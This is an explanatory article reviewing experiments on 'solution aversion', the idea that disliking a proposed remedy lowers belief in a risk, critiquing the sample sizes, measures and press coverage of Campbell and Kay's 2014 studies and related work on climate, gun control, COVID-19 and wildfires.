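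The two proposals gave government different roles, but they also differed in the benefits they described. The green technology text said the country would make money and lead the world, while the regulation text mentioned neither benefit. Republicans might have responded to the prospect of profit, to national pride or to the more hopeful tone, even if they had no particular attachment to free markets. A test of ideology alone would need remedies that cost the same and sound equally optimistic, and that differ only in the government's role.

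According to Duke Today, participants also had to evaluate the proposal they read. If they did this before answering the questions about warming, those who had just criticized a regulation may have wanted their next answers to sound consistent with the criticism. That makes it harder to know whether people would have changed their answers after merely reading about the proposal in a newspaper. This doesn't make the result artificial, because people often do the same in political discussions outside the laboratory.

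The temperature question also reduces a forecast to a yes or no. Counting people who expected at least 3.2 degrees is a natural choice, since that was the figure in the text, but it treats a forecast of 3.1 degrees the same as a forecast of no warming, and 3.2 the same as 8. If ten people would repeat the panel's figure after reading about green technology but say 3 degrees after reading about regulation, the share who accept the forecast would fall from 100% to zero, although the average forecast would fall by only 0.2 degrees. The share would also fall to zero if reading about regulation convinced all ten that there would be no warming at all. Only the average forecasts would show the difference between these two cases.

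Researchers can also try several cutoffs, and a team that tries 2, 3, 3.2 and 4 degrees has four chances to find a gap. There is no sign that Campbell and Kay did this, and a skeptical reader would have chosen the same cutoff, the figure in the text. Preregistration would have settled the question, but psychologists rarely preregistered their studies in 2014. The two questions about human causes offer some reassurance, because the gap runs in the same direction in all three rows of the table. But the rows are not separate confirmations, since the same 40 people answered all three questions and an unusual group of 18 would have distorted every row.

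Campbell and Kay recruited their participants online, so their percentages aren't reliable estimates for the whole country. The 22% of Republicans who believed the forecast were four of 18 volunteers, who may have been younger or better educated than other Republican voters. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two remedies fair for the people who took part. Republicans who don't volunteer for online studies might react more strongly or less strongly, because volunteers may read more attentively than the public does but may also have weaker party loyalties.

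### Differences among Republicans

Study 3 avoided some of these problems by including only Republicans (120 of them). They read about the health damage caused by air pollution, including a warning that Sunstein attributes to the American Lung Association, and about a remedy that relied on either government regulation or the free market. Campbell and Kay found that the remedy mattered more to participants with a stronger free-market ideology, who were readier to accept the health warning when the remedy relied on the free market.

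Study 3 tests the theory more directly than the warming experiment does. If Republicans in Study 2 had only been reacting to a phrase they associated with Democrats, there would be no obvious reason for their reaction to depend on their view of markets. Kay argued in Duke Today that the more a remedy threatens people, the more likely they are to deny the problem, and Study 3 tested a prediction of that kind. Because everyone in the study belonged to the same party, party membership cannot explain the differences between them.

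Other factors may still explain these results. Republicans who believe most strongly in free markets may also follow politics more closely, or have more friends who complain about environmental agencies. Identity-protective cognition would then produce the same pattern as a threat to personal values. The study therefore makes a threat to personal values a more plausible explanation than party loyalty alone, but it does not rule out the influence of a person's immediate circle.

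The study's sample of 120 people also limits how small an effect it could detect. Assuming an even split between the two remedies, the relationship between ideology and belief would have had to differ between the groups by about 0.36 standard deviations of belief per standard deviation of ideology to reach significance. If ideology was unrelated to belief in one group, the correlation in the other would have had to be about 0.36 in either direction, which is large for research on attitudes. As in Study 2, a significant result could easily overstate the true effect.

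The result can also be read as attraction to a remedy. Both Sunstein and *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* describe free-market supporters as accepting the science more when the remedy was market-friendly.

### Gun control and violent break-ins

The first three studies concerned conservatives and the environment, so they couldn't show whether people on the left behave the same way. The results could also have been explained by conservatives being unusually suspicious of science, or less concerned about pollution to begin with. Study 4 reversed the politics by including a remedy that liberals tend to dislike. In it, 198 people answered questions about "intruder violence", meaning violence by criminals who break into homes. Some read that stricter gun control would reduce the problem. Others read that gun control made it worse, which implied that looser laws were the remedy.

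People who supported gun control rated intruder violence as less severe when the remedy was looser gun laws. The drop was at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is not trivial. According to Duke Today, they were more likely to downplay how often violent break-ins happen, so the effect extended to their beliefs about the risk itself, not just the priority they gave it.

Supporters of gun rights should have shown the opposite pattern, taking intruder violence less seriously when the remedy was gun control. Their answers leaned that way, but by too little for Campbell and Kay to rule out chance. The effect may be weaker for them on this issue, because someone who keeps a gun for protection already has a reason to think that break-ins are dangerous, whatever remedy is proposed. Or the study may have had too few supporters of gun rights to detect a shift of ordinary size.

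The experiment is good evidence that conservatives aren't the only people who respond to remedies in this way, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equally prone to it. Campbell told Duke Today that people deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center", but the studies didn't test for the effect among people in the center. They contain one example from the left and two from the right, and these differ in both the issues and the questions used, so the results can't be used to compare the size of the effect across the political spectrum.

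The gun texts also made opposite factual claims, and a reader who thinks one of those claims is false has reason to distrust the rest of the text. For example, a supporter of gun control who knows the research on firearms may believe the claim that gun laws increase violence is false, and might reasonably give less weight to what the same writer says about how often break-ins happen. The warming texts are less open to this objection because they attributed the forecast to the climate panel, and most readers had no firm reason to think that either proposal contained a false statement.

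### The authors' case for the studies together

Campbell and Kay wrote in their abstract that Republicans' greater skepticism about environmental science "may be partly attributable" to a conflict between their values and the most widely discussed remedies. They did not claim that any one of the experiments was decisive. According to Duke Today, other factors also influence how people see the policy implications of science, and larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. Campbell told Physics Today that the research contributed a synthesis of earlier work and controlled tests in several domains.

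The best answer to the criticism of Study 2 is that the four studies cover different people and issues. A chance imbalance in random assignment among 40 Republicans cannot explain why 120 other Republicans reacted to a remedy for air pollution according to their views on markets, or why supporters of gun control reacted to a proposal for looser gun laws. Objections to one experiment often don't apply to the next. For instance, Study 3 tested only Republicans, so party differences can't explain its result, and conservatives' attitudes to science can't explain the result of Study 4.

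But breadth protects better against an unusual text or group of participants than against small samples. If the true effect is modest, three experiments that can each detect only large effects will all overstate it, and their agreement won't correct the error. Because each experiment used a different issue, none repeated another closely enough to check its result. Even if the remedy affected belief in all three cases, there is little indication of whether the typical effect is closer to 5 points or 35.

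### How the press reported the results

The research quickly reached a large audience. According to Duke Today, the university's news story had more than 108,000 page views, about 47,000 of them from Reddit, making it the most widely read story since the news site started in 2006. Kay followed the reaction on Twitter and noticed that liberals were among the most dismissive, some because they found the conclusions "too kind to conservatives". Campbell compiled articles to give reporters context and said that researchers should describe their work and its limitations precisely.

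The university's own story correctly reported the temperature question, which produced the smallest of the three gaps, so it did not pick the most dramatic number. The story said the largest experimental sample was 188, ten fewer than in Study 4, but it did tell readers that the samples were in the low hundreds.

Sunstein's column in the Bangor Daily News used the most dramatic comparison. He wrote that 64% of Republicans agreed with the climate panel when the remedy was green technology and only 17% when it was regulation. In the paper, those figures are for people who thought climate change was real, human-caused and fixable. The panel's statement, as Sunstein quoted it, did not cover whether warming could be fixed.

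Adding "fixable" to the question makes the answers depend partly on what people think of the remedy. A Republican who accepts that humans are warming the planet, but thinks regulation is useless, might well answer after reading about regulation that the problem can't be fixed. The 17% figure treats this person as an unbeliever, although their belief in the risk is unchanged. If people answered consistently, the table shows that three of the six Republicans in the regulation group who accepted human-caused warming did not think it was fixable, compared with one of the 15 in the green technology group. These four people's answers widen the gap from 35 points to 47.

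Sunstein also wrote that the researchers had tested "a large number of participants", although the sample included only 40 Republicans. He called the result powerful evidence that hostility to costly regulation motivates many climate skeptics. IFLScience, a popular science website, went further, saying the study had demonstrated that dislike of remedies drives the refusal to accept well-established science. Neither account gave much weight to Campbell and Kay's qualifier "partly". In New York Magazine, Jesse Singal described the participants as "online skeptics", although Campbell and Kay had recruited Republicans and Democrats, and most of the Republicans in Study 1 accepted the science.

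The writers disagreed about what campaigners should do with the finding. Sunstein concluded that the parties would agree on climate science only if someone could show that cutting emissions was broadly compatible with free markets and high growth. Physics Today reports that Chris Mooney of the Washington Post warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would reduce polarization over the climate. In the experiment, each person read about one remedy chosen by the researchers and answered questions about it in the same sitting. Outside the experiment, a Republican who hears a senator praise green technology has usually heard about carbon taxes too, and will probably hear about them again from the senator's opponents.

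## Experiments with other remedies and other risks

The 2014 warming experiment included only 40 Republicans, and everyone in it read about a remedy. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had already tested a similar idea on a much larger scale and included a group that read about no remedy. They collected their data in the summer of 2011, circulated a working paper in 2012 and published the final version in 2015. Other researchers have since applied the idea to COVID-19. Experiments on wildfires and on adapting to climate change are less directly relevant to solution aversion.

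### Emission limits and geoengineering

The polling company YouGov recruited 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. Kahan and colleagues dropped people who finished in under six minutes, which left 2,829. Each person first read one of three invented news stories. In one, a group of scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, the same group called for geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air or vessels that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The third story, the control, described a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of new traffic lights.

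Everyone then read the same excerpt from a scientific article. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, so the planned limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts. The excerpt proposed no remedy. Participants rated how convincing the study was and said whether they thought its authors were biased, whether its computer models were unreliable, and whether policymakers should wait for more research.

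The researchers measured people's outlooks on two scales. The individualism scale included statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and the hierarchy scale covered equal rights and the distribution of wealth. Hierarchical individualists score high on both scales and tend to doubt climate risks, while egalitarian communitarians score low on both and tend to accept them.

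The regression results in the 2012 draft imply the ratings below for people one standard deviation from the average on both scales. Each rating is given in standard deviations above or below the average participant's rating.

| Outlook | After emission limits | After traffic lights | After geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | +0.88 | +0.67 | +0.62 |
| Hierarchical individualist | −0.84 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
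| Gap between them | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

The gap was 0.52 standard deviations (30%) smaller after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits. The draft's standard errors imply a margin of error of about ±0.2 for each such difference, so this one is unlikely to be due to chance.

Compared with the control group's traffic-light story, emission limits widened the gap by 0.32 and geoengineering narrowed it by 0.20. The narrowing is about as large as the margin of error, and Kahan and colleagues describe polarization in the geoengineering and control groups as comparable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that talk of emission limits increases polarization than that talk of geoengineering reduces it.

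### Which readers changed their minds

The table shows that, compared with the traffic-light story, reading about emission limits lowered hierarchical individualists' trust in the study by 0.11 and raised egalitarian communitarians' trust by 0.21. Solution aversion could explain the fall but not the rise, so about two-thirds of the widening in the gap between the groups looks like solution attraction among people who already favored limits. The margin of error on the fall is about as large as the fall itself, so the experiment can't rule out that emission limits had no effect on the people most likely to dislike them.

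The researchers also compared the two remedies directly, dividing participants at the midpoint of each scale. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 higher after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The average rating barely changed, so switching remedies would not have helped someone who wanted more people to accept the science. Kahan and colleagues reply that the aim should be to reduce antagonism between the groups, so that they consider evidence with open minds and agree more over time. Their experiment took place in one sitting, so it could not test whether agreement does grow.

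These shifts are much smaller than the one in the 2014 experiment. In the table, hierarchical individualists rate the study 0.26 standard deviations higher when the remedy was geoengineering than when it was emission limits. If a group were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a shift of that size would change the answers of about 10 people in 100. The corresponding figure for Republicans in 2014 was about 33 in 100 for the temperature forecast, though the questions and the pair of remedies were different.

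Because a person can distrust one study and still think that climate change is dangerous, the researchers measured belief in the risk separately. They asked whether temperatures were rising, whether humans were responsible, and how much harm would follow. The gap between the two outlooks on this scale was 1.66 standard deviations after the traffic-light story, 1.78 after emission limits and 1.66 after geoengineering, and the differences among these gaps were not statistically significant. Hierarchical individualists scored −0.90 after the traffic-light story and −0.88 after emission limits, so the remedy they were supposed to dislike did not lower their belief in the risk.

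Kahan and colleagues had not expected much movement on that scale, because people had heard about climate change for years and one more article should not change a settled opinion. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment shows only that a remedy can affect how people judge a new piece of evidence. Whether many such judgments eventually change their belief in the risk has to be inferred.

The design weakens another explanation, that readers reasonably discounted a warning because it came from someone who wanted the remedy. Both news stories said the study was by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no connection with the scientists who proposed the remedy, so a careful reader had little reason to trust the study less because of what those scientists wanted. But some readers may have missed this statement or assumed that all climate scientists want the same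 policies.

The results also bear on whether people were defending a belief about government or their ties to a group. Switching from emission limits to geoengineering weakened the link between hierarchy and distrust of the study by 0.17, and the link between individualism and distrust by 0.09. If people had objected mainly to government intervention, the link with individualism should have weakened more. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, but they give no sign that dislike of government was the main cause. They also fit Kahan's view that people treat evidence about climate change as a sign of which side someone is on.

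### Skuce's objection to the geoengineering story

Skuce (2015) argued in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the experiment had tested the effect of misinformation. The researchers' abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits. But in the news story, a scientist dismissed limits as "wasteful and futile" and said that geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of regulation. The story did not mention any uncertainty about whether the technology would work.

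Geoengineering would involve much of what hierarchical individualists dislike about emission limits. Removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive, and fossil fuel consumers or taxpayers would have to pay. Skuce cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate of $400 to $1,000 a ton. Reflecting sunlight is cheap, but countries would have to agree on who controls the planet's temperature and how to compensate the regions that lose out. Skuce suspected that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering less if they had known this. He also pointed to a Brookings poll in which a large majority of those who denied that warming was happening thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

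The objection doesn't change the basic experimental finding. Researchers assigned the stories at random, so the difference in ratings came from the stories, whether or not they were accurate. But the objection does weaken the practical conclusion, because a campaigner who has to tell the truth can't promise a painless remedy. If solution aversion is real, an honest account of carbon prices and a global authority might put off the same readers whom the invented story attracted. The story also combined praise for one remedy with an attack on the other. Hierarchical individualists may have viewed the science more favorably because an expert had just agreed with them about regulation. If so, an equally optimistic story without the attack would have had less effect.

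The pictures differed too. The story about emission limits showed smokestacks and Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the other showed artists' impressions of the new technology. The researchers chose the images to strengthen each story's cultural message, so it is impossible to tell how much the remedy itself contributed. Presentation can matter even when the remedy doesn't change. In *Their Economy and Our Health*, for example, messages about climate change's harm to public health divided liberals and conservatives more than messages about its harm to the economy.

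Skuce also observed that the error bars around the gaps overlapped considerably, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap. If two independent estimates each have a margin of m, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 2m apart, but the difference between them is already significant at about 1.4m. The researchers found a significant difference when they directly tested emission limits against geoengineering.

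Skuce's comparison of the two countries is more informative. In the draft's figures, the American gap was 2.46 standard deviations after the story about emission limits, 2.06 after traffic lights and 1.88 after geoengineering. The English gaps were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50. Changing the story moved the American gap by at most 0.58, while the gap between the countries was at least 1.26 for every story. Skuce argued that the English hear much the same messages about the climate as Americans do, so messages are unlikely to explain why Americans are so divided.

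### Nuclear power as a remedy

An earlier experiment used an existing remedy. *The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Kahan, Gastil and colleagues, 2007) reported on surveys and experiments with some 5,000 Americans about several disputed risks. In the climate change experiment, some people read that the solution to global warming was stricter pollution controls, while others read that it was more nuclear power.

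According to the *Second National Risk & Culture Study*, people with individualistic and hierarchical outlooks were less willing to believe information about global warming when the proposed solution was antipollution measures than when it was nuclear power. The information concerned whether warming exists, whether humans cause it, and whether it seriously endangers society. Accepting those claims is closer to believing in the risk than rating one scientific article is, so this experiment tests solution aversion more directly than the geoengineering experiment does. It preceded Campbell and Kay's paper by seven years.

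Skuce's objection has less force here, because nuclear reactors already generate electricity with very low carbon emissions. It is harder to explain why individualists found nuclear power easier to accept, since it isn't an obvious free-market remedy. In the United States, a company needs a federal license to build a commercial reactor, and a strict supporter of free markets might object to that as much as to a limit on emissions. Kahan and colleagues argue that nuclear power affirms the identity of people with individualist values, who admire industry and technology.

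Individualists might also have inferred that someone calling for more nuclear power wasn't using the climate as a pretext for their usual demands, since many environmental groups have long opposed nuclear power. By the earlier reasoning about likelihood ratios, a warning from such a person deserves more weight.

### Estimating deaths from COVID-19

In September 2020, researchers tested solution aversion on a newer risk, the COVID-19 pandemic, although American politicians had already divided over it. They recruited 611 people, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed attention checks. The results appeared in *Science Communication* in 2021.

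Each participant watched a one-minute video. One version stressed the need for strict government policies to control the virus, while the other stressed the value of market competition in dealing with it. Neither mentioned specific measures such as masks, because the researchers wanted to avoid reactions to particular rules. A conservative who wears a mask, for example, might still prefer a market approach. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts for the United States: 280,000 deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimate for each scenario on a scale from 200,000 to 600,000.

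Participants answered these questions with numbers, which avoids the drawback of the yes-or-no measure in the 2014 warming experiment. The estimate for the second scenario also comes close to measuring how bad people think the harm would be if nobody acted. The estimate for the first scenario depends partly on how well people think the guidelines work, so someone who thinks the virus is very dangerous could still give a low number if they think the guidelines work extremely well.

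Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the regulation video, as solution aversion predicts, but only when they assumed people would follow the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets did too, but only when they assumed people would not follow the guidelines. Liberals and people with little enthusiasm for free markets gave similar estimates after either video.

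It is hard to see why ideology should matter in one scenario and free-market support in the other. If dislike of regulation caused conservatives to doubt the forecast, the two traits should have produced similar patterns. Both traits may matter a little in both scenarios, and chance may have made two of the four results statistically significant. Finding a significant result in one scenario but not in the other does not show that the two scenarios differ.

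With four tests, chance alone could also have produced the significant results. If the videos had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of two or more false positives would be about 1.4%. But the tests were not independent, because conservatives tend to favor free markets and people who give a high estimate for one scenario are likely to do so for the other. The true probability is therefore higher. The results are moderate evidence that the videos affected beliefs and weak evidence about which trait made people susceptible.

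The sample was large enough to detect smaller effects than the 2014 studies could. By the calculation used earlier for the air pollution study, the relationship between a trait and an estimate would have to differ between the two groups by about 0.19 standard deviations to reach significance, compared with 0.36 for a sample of 120. But the researchers excluded 28% of the people they recruited, which could have distorted the comparison if, say, conservatives who hated the regulation video were especially likely to abandon the survey. Serious distortion is less likely because the remaining groups had nearly the same average ideology and support for free markets.

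Nobody watched a video without a remedy, so the difference could reflect solution attraction as well as solution aversion, as in the 2014 warming experiment. The scale also started at 200,000, so people who believed that officials were greatly exaggerating the death toll could not say so.

The researchers also asked about policies, and liberals were less supportive of emergency authorization for COVID-19 vaccines after the market video than after the regulation video. Emergency authorization lets the Food and Drug Administration allow use of a product before full approval. The researchers suggested that liberals saw this as a market remedy because it relaxes government control, or that they distrusted an approval process that had become political and the market video made them warier still. Either way, the liberals changed their view of a remedy but not their estimates of the danger, so this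 is not solution aversion as defined here.

People who watched the market video supported funding vaccine research more than those who watched the regulation video, with average ratings of 4.55 and 4.38. Government would have supplied the money, so praise for competition seems to have increased support for public spending. Many people may want government to fund research and companies to compete over the results, and a message that links the two may appeal to people who would reject either by itself.

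Researchers could extend this work to other risks by borrowing the design of *Controversy matters*. In that experiment, people read an opinion piece by a scientist about the flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either only described the danger, called for legislation to warn the public, or called for legislation to regulate and mandate solutions. The researchers studied how credible the scientist seemed. Another team could use the same texts and ask how dangerous each problem was. Comparing answers with those for the version without a remedy would show whether a mandate lowers belief or a milder law raises it. Asking about credibility too would help show whether people doubt the problem because they have stopped trusting the scientist.

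### Adapting to climate change instead of slowing it

Governments can respond to climate change by cutting emissions (mitigation) or by preparing for its effects (adaptation), for example with sea walls and stricter building codes. Many conservatives who dislike mitigation have less reason to dislike adaptation, because it fits with self-reliance and doesn't require giving up fossil fuels. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis in Florida and Greg Abbott in Texas have funded large adaptation projects without endorsing the need to address climate change.

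Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 for a preregistered experiment, reported in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*. Everyone answered questions about adaptation and then about mitigation. A random half saw adaptation questions that referred only to extreme weather, while the other half saw versions that added that human-induced climate change was causing it.

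When the questions referred only to extreme weather, Republicans scored 4.60 on adaptation beliefs and 4.22 on mitigation beliefs, on scales from 1 to 7. They also supported adaptation policies more than mitigation policies (4.59 versus 4.18). Mentioning climate change lowered adaptation beliefs to 4.34 and support for adaptation policies to 4.23, which removed most of the advantage over mitigation. Adaptation beliefs fell more among people who identified strongly with the party (from 4.51 to 4.14) than among those with weaker ties (from 4.80 to 4.77), but the difference between the two groups did not reach statistical significance.

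Republicans' higher score for adaptation (4.60) than for mitigation (4.22) is not clear evidence of solution aversion, because the two scores come from different questions. The adaptation questions asked whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse, whereas the mitigation questions asked whether climate change was happening and whether humans were causing it. A Republican who thinks that hurricanes are getting stronger for natural reasons would score high on the first set and low on the second, even if the remedy had no effect on their beliefs.

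The belief scores also included questions about the remedies themselves. Bayes and colleagues asked whether adapting to extreme weather was important and whether people should do more of it, and they asked similar questions about reducing climate change. Someone could accept that the climate is changing and still say that reducing the change is unimportant, perhaps because they think it is too late. That answer would lower their mitigation score without indicating any doubt about the danger.

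The fixed order of the questions adds to the difficulty. Everyone answered the adaptation questions first, because the researchers were withholding a phrase from half the sample and didn't want mentions of reducing climate change to give it away. That order was sensible for studying the phrase, but by the time people reached the mitigation questions, they may have tired of the survey or felt they had already shown enough concern. Without a group that answered in the opposite order, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the order.

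The researchers randomly assigned only the wording of the adaptation questions, so the evidence about the phrase "human-induced climate change" is stronger than the evidence about the remedies. But even this result could arise without motivated reasoning. Someone who doesn't think humans are changing the climate would logically answer no when asked whether extreme weather harms "due to human-induced climate change" are getting worse, even if they expect worse storms every year.

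Republicans also said they were more willing to take mitigation measures themselves than adaptation measures (2.99 versus 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the extreme weather group). This reverses the pattern for beliefs and policies. Bayes and colleagues suggest that the choice of actions may explain the reversal, since the mitigation list included money-saving light bulbs that use less energy, while the adaptation list included expenses such as sandbags and extra insurance.

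The published version, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026), adds a second preregistered experiment that included Democrats. The results for Republicans were similar. Democrats supported mitigation more than adaptation, and mentioning climate change had no comparable effect on them. This makes it less likely that the Republican results came only from question order or easier wording, which should have swayed Democrats in the same direction. The comparison still does not test solution aversion. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about sea walls or emission cuts, then ask everyone the same question about how much damage a warmer climate would do if governments did nothing.

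Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that leaving climate change out of the discussion may win Republican support for flood defenses but draw attention away from longer-term consequences that Democrats want to address. If so, a remedy that makes one part of a risk easier to accept could lead people to neglect the rest.

### Wildfires and the reversed question

In another experiment, a representative sample of American adults read a politician's statement about wildfires, which blamed them on climate change in one version but not in the other. Republicans who read the version blaming climate change rated the politician as less capable of dealing with future wildfires and less sympathetic to the victims. They were also less likely to support an energy tax intended to protect against wildfires and other natural disasters. The effects on Democrats and independents were weaker and generally not significant.

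Here the researchers changed the description of the problem and measured support for the remedy, whereas a test of solution aversion changes the remedy and measures belief in the problem. The results show that a disputed explanation can make people oppose a policy, which reverses the cause and effect in solution aversion.

Republicans may even have reacted logically, given what they already believed. Under the rule described earlier, whether a remedy is worth its cost depends partly on e, the share of the loss that it prevents. Suppose a voter thinks that fires spread because forests are neglected. If a politician mentions only wildfires, the voter may assume that the energy tax would pay for clearing brush, and put e at 50%. If the politician also mentions climate change, the voter may conclude that the tax is meant to cut emissions, and put e near zero. The voter would then reject the tax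 while believing just as firmly that wildfires are dangerous.

The same people might also show solution aversion, since disbelief in a risk can lower support for a remedy while dislike of the remedy deepens the disbelief. But the wildfire experiment can't provide evidence that dislike deepens disbelief, and it gives a reason for caution about any survey in which the two opinions are correlated. The table shows how closely each experiment comes to testing whether a disliked remedy lowers belief in a risk.

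| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | How directly it tests solution aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (Kahan and colleagues) | Emission limits, geoengineering or an unrelated story | Trust in a climate study, and belief in climate risk | Directly for belief in the risk, where the gap did not change significantly; less directly for trust in the study |
| Nuclear power (Kahan and colleagues) | Antipollution measures or nuclear power | Willingness to credit information that warming is real, human-caused and dangerous | Fairly directly, though people may also have judged the speaker by the remedy |
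| COVID-19 | A video on government regulation or market competition | Estimated deaths in two scenarios, and support for policies | Directly for the death estimates, but without a no-remedy group |
| Adaptation (Bayes and colleagues) | Whether adaptation questions mentioned climate change | Beliefs, policy support and intended behavior | Indirectly, because each remedy had its own belief questions |
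| Wildfires | Whether a politician blamed climate change | Opinion of the politician, and support for an energy tax | Not at all, because it tests the effect of the problem's description on support for the remedy |

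## Replications, pooled results and null findings

None of the experiments with other remedies was a direct replication, which would repeat one of the 2014 studies with its original texts and questions but new participants. That would be the simplest way to find out whether the result from 40 Republicans was misleading. The open-science group FORRT keeps an online atlas of replication attempts, which covers more than 4,400 findings according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*. In August 2026, FORRT's page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published Campbell and Kay's paper, listed 137 studies from the journal. Three dated from 2014, and Campbell and Kay's paper was not among them.

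FORRT warns that the atlas is incomplete, so someone may have run a replication that it doesn't list. Since the entry is missing, the atlas doesn't record a failed replication either.

A useful replication would have to be much larger than the original 2014 warming experiment, which had 121 people. If the choice of remedy shifts Republicans' belief by 0.3 standard deviations and doesn't affect Democrats, a team would need about 1,400 people, half of them Republicans, for an 80% chance of detecting that interaction effect. It would need more if it added a group that read about no remedy. Without such a study, readers can still consider how large the effects of climate messages usually are and how often similar findings hold up.

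### How much climate messages usually change

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a message about climate change and others to a control group that received none. The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

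Messages intended to raise belief or concern had an average effect of g = 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.10. If half of a control group accepted a claim, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 53%. The average was 0.07 for conservatives and 0.09 for moderates and liberals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 2014 result can be expressed on nearly the same scale. The odds of accepting human-caused climate change were 15 to 7 for Republicans who read about green technology and 6 to 12 for those who read about regulation.

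odds ratio = (15 / 7) / (6 / 12) ≈ 4.3

d = ln(4.3) × √3 / π ≈ 0.8

The measure d is g without the correction. The conversion assumes that a yes-or-no answer reflects a degree of belief that varies smoothly from person to person. The result is ten times the average Rode and colleagues found. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.5, so the 2014 data are compatible with an effect as small as that average.

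The 0.8 is the gap in belief between two remedies, whereas the pooled average of 0.08 is the gap between a message and no message. If green technology raised belief by 0.4 and regulation lowered it by 0.4, each remedy would differ from a control group by only half the published gap, but that would still be five times the pooled average.

The 0.8 is also for Republicans only, the group that Campbell and Kay expected to react. An average over everyone would hide a strong reaction in one party, although the 0.07 for conservatives suggests that this isn't why the pooled effect is small. The variety of the pooled messages is a better reason for caution. They included statements about the scientific consensus, appeals to religion and descriptions of local damage. Many proposed no remedy, and solution aversion doesn't predict how conservatives respond to those. Rode and colleagues had only four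 samples that tested economic messages, too few to separate the effect of praising free markets from that of warning about economic damage. The 2014 warming experiment did not meet their criteria because it had no control group.

Solution aversion concerns a fall in belief, so messages that lower belief may be a fairer comparison. Some of the pooled experiments included misinformation or skeptics' arguments, which had an average effect of −0.29, more than three times as large as the effect of messages meant to persuade. Among Republicans who read about green technology, 68% accepted human-caused warming. An effect of −0.29 would reduce that share to about 56%, but in the regulation group it was 33%. It would be surprising if a proposal for regulation, attached to a forecast from the climate panel, lowered belief more than a text written to cast doubt on climate science.

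In the pooled results, the messages raised belief that climate change is happening by 0.12 on average, but support for climate policy by only 0.01. People who dislike climate policies therefore seem able to accept a little more of the science without first being persuaded about the policies. These are averages over all participants, so a minority who strongly dislike regulation might behave differently.

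### Why first results tend to be too large

In a study as small as the 2014 warming experiment, only a large estimate can be statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published estimates from small studies tend to be too high. If journals published every result, the estimates that were too high and too low would roughly cancel out.

Suppose 100 teams each compare a group of 22 people with a group of 18, and the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. About nine teams would find a significant difference in the expected direction, and their estimates would average almost 0.8. Someone who read only those nine papers would think the effect was about four times its real size. An estimate of 0.8 from 40 people is therefore weak evidence of a large effect if a null result would have gone unpublished.

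*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of tests from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers. In psychology the figure was between 42.5% and 49%. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, equivalent to a fall in d from about 0.5 to 0.2. Low statistical power can't explain many of the failures, since most replications were almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. Some decline in effect size was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results, which include more overestimates than underestimates.

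If the 2014 effect shrank in the same proportion, d would fall from 0.8 to about 0.3. If 33% of Republicans accepted human-caused warming after reading about regulation, about 46% would accept it after reading about green technology. That 13-point gap would still matter to a campaigner, but it is much smaller than the 35 points that Campbell and Kay found. This is a crude forecast for any single study, because the effect was no smaller in the replication for about a fifth of the papers examined in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

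### The trouble with subgroup effects

A framing experiment tests whether people respond differently to an issue when a message stresses one aspect of it instead of another. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues reviewed 121 such experiments published between 2007 and mid-2020 in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*. None of the experiments was preregistered. In 111 of them (92%), the researchers reported a significant main effect, meaning an effect on participants as a whole.

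That success rate is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.08. The experiments that Rode and colleagues pooled averaged about 1,000 participants each. With 1,000 people split evenly between a message and a control group, a true effect of 0.08 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Unpublished null results are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. But framing researchers also often measure several outcomes, which gives them more chances of a significant result, and some frames may work much better than average.

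Fesenfeld and colleagues asked researchers whether they had found non-significant effects in their framing experiments. Of the 63 who replied, 50 had. Of these, 38 had tried to publish the non-significant results and 24 had succeeded, usually by combining them with significant results in the same paper. Only about a third of the researchers contacted replied, and those frustrated with journals may have been more willing to answer.

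Rode and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign of publication bias in their pooled data, possibly because they asked authors for unpublished details and calculated effects for every attitude a study measured, including those its paper barely discussed. Their average of 0.08 may therefore be more trustworthy than the results reported in the individual papers.

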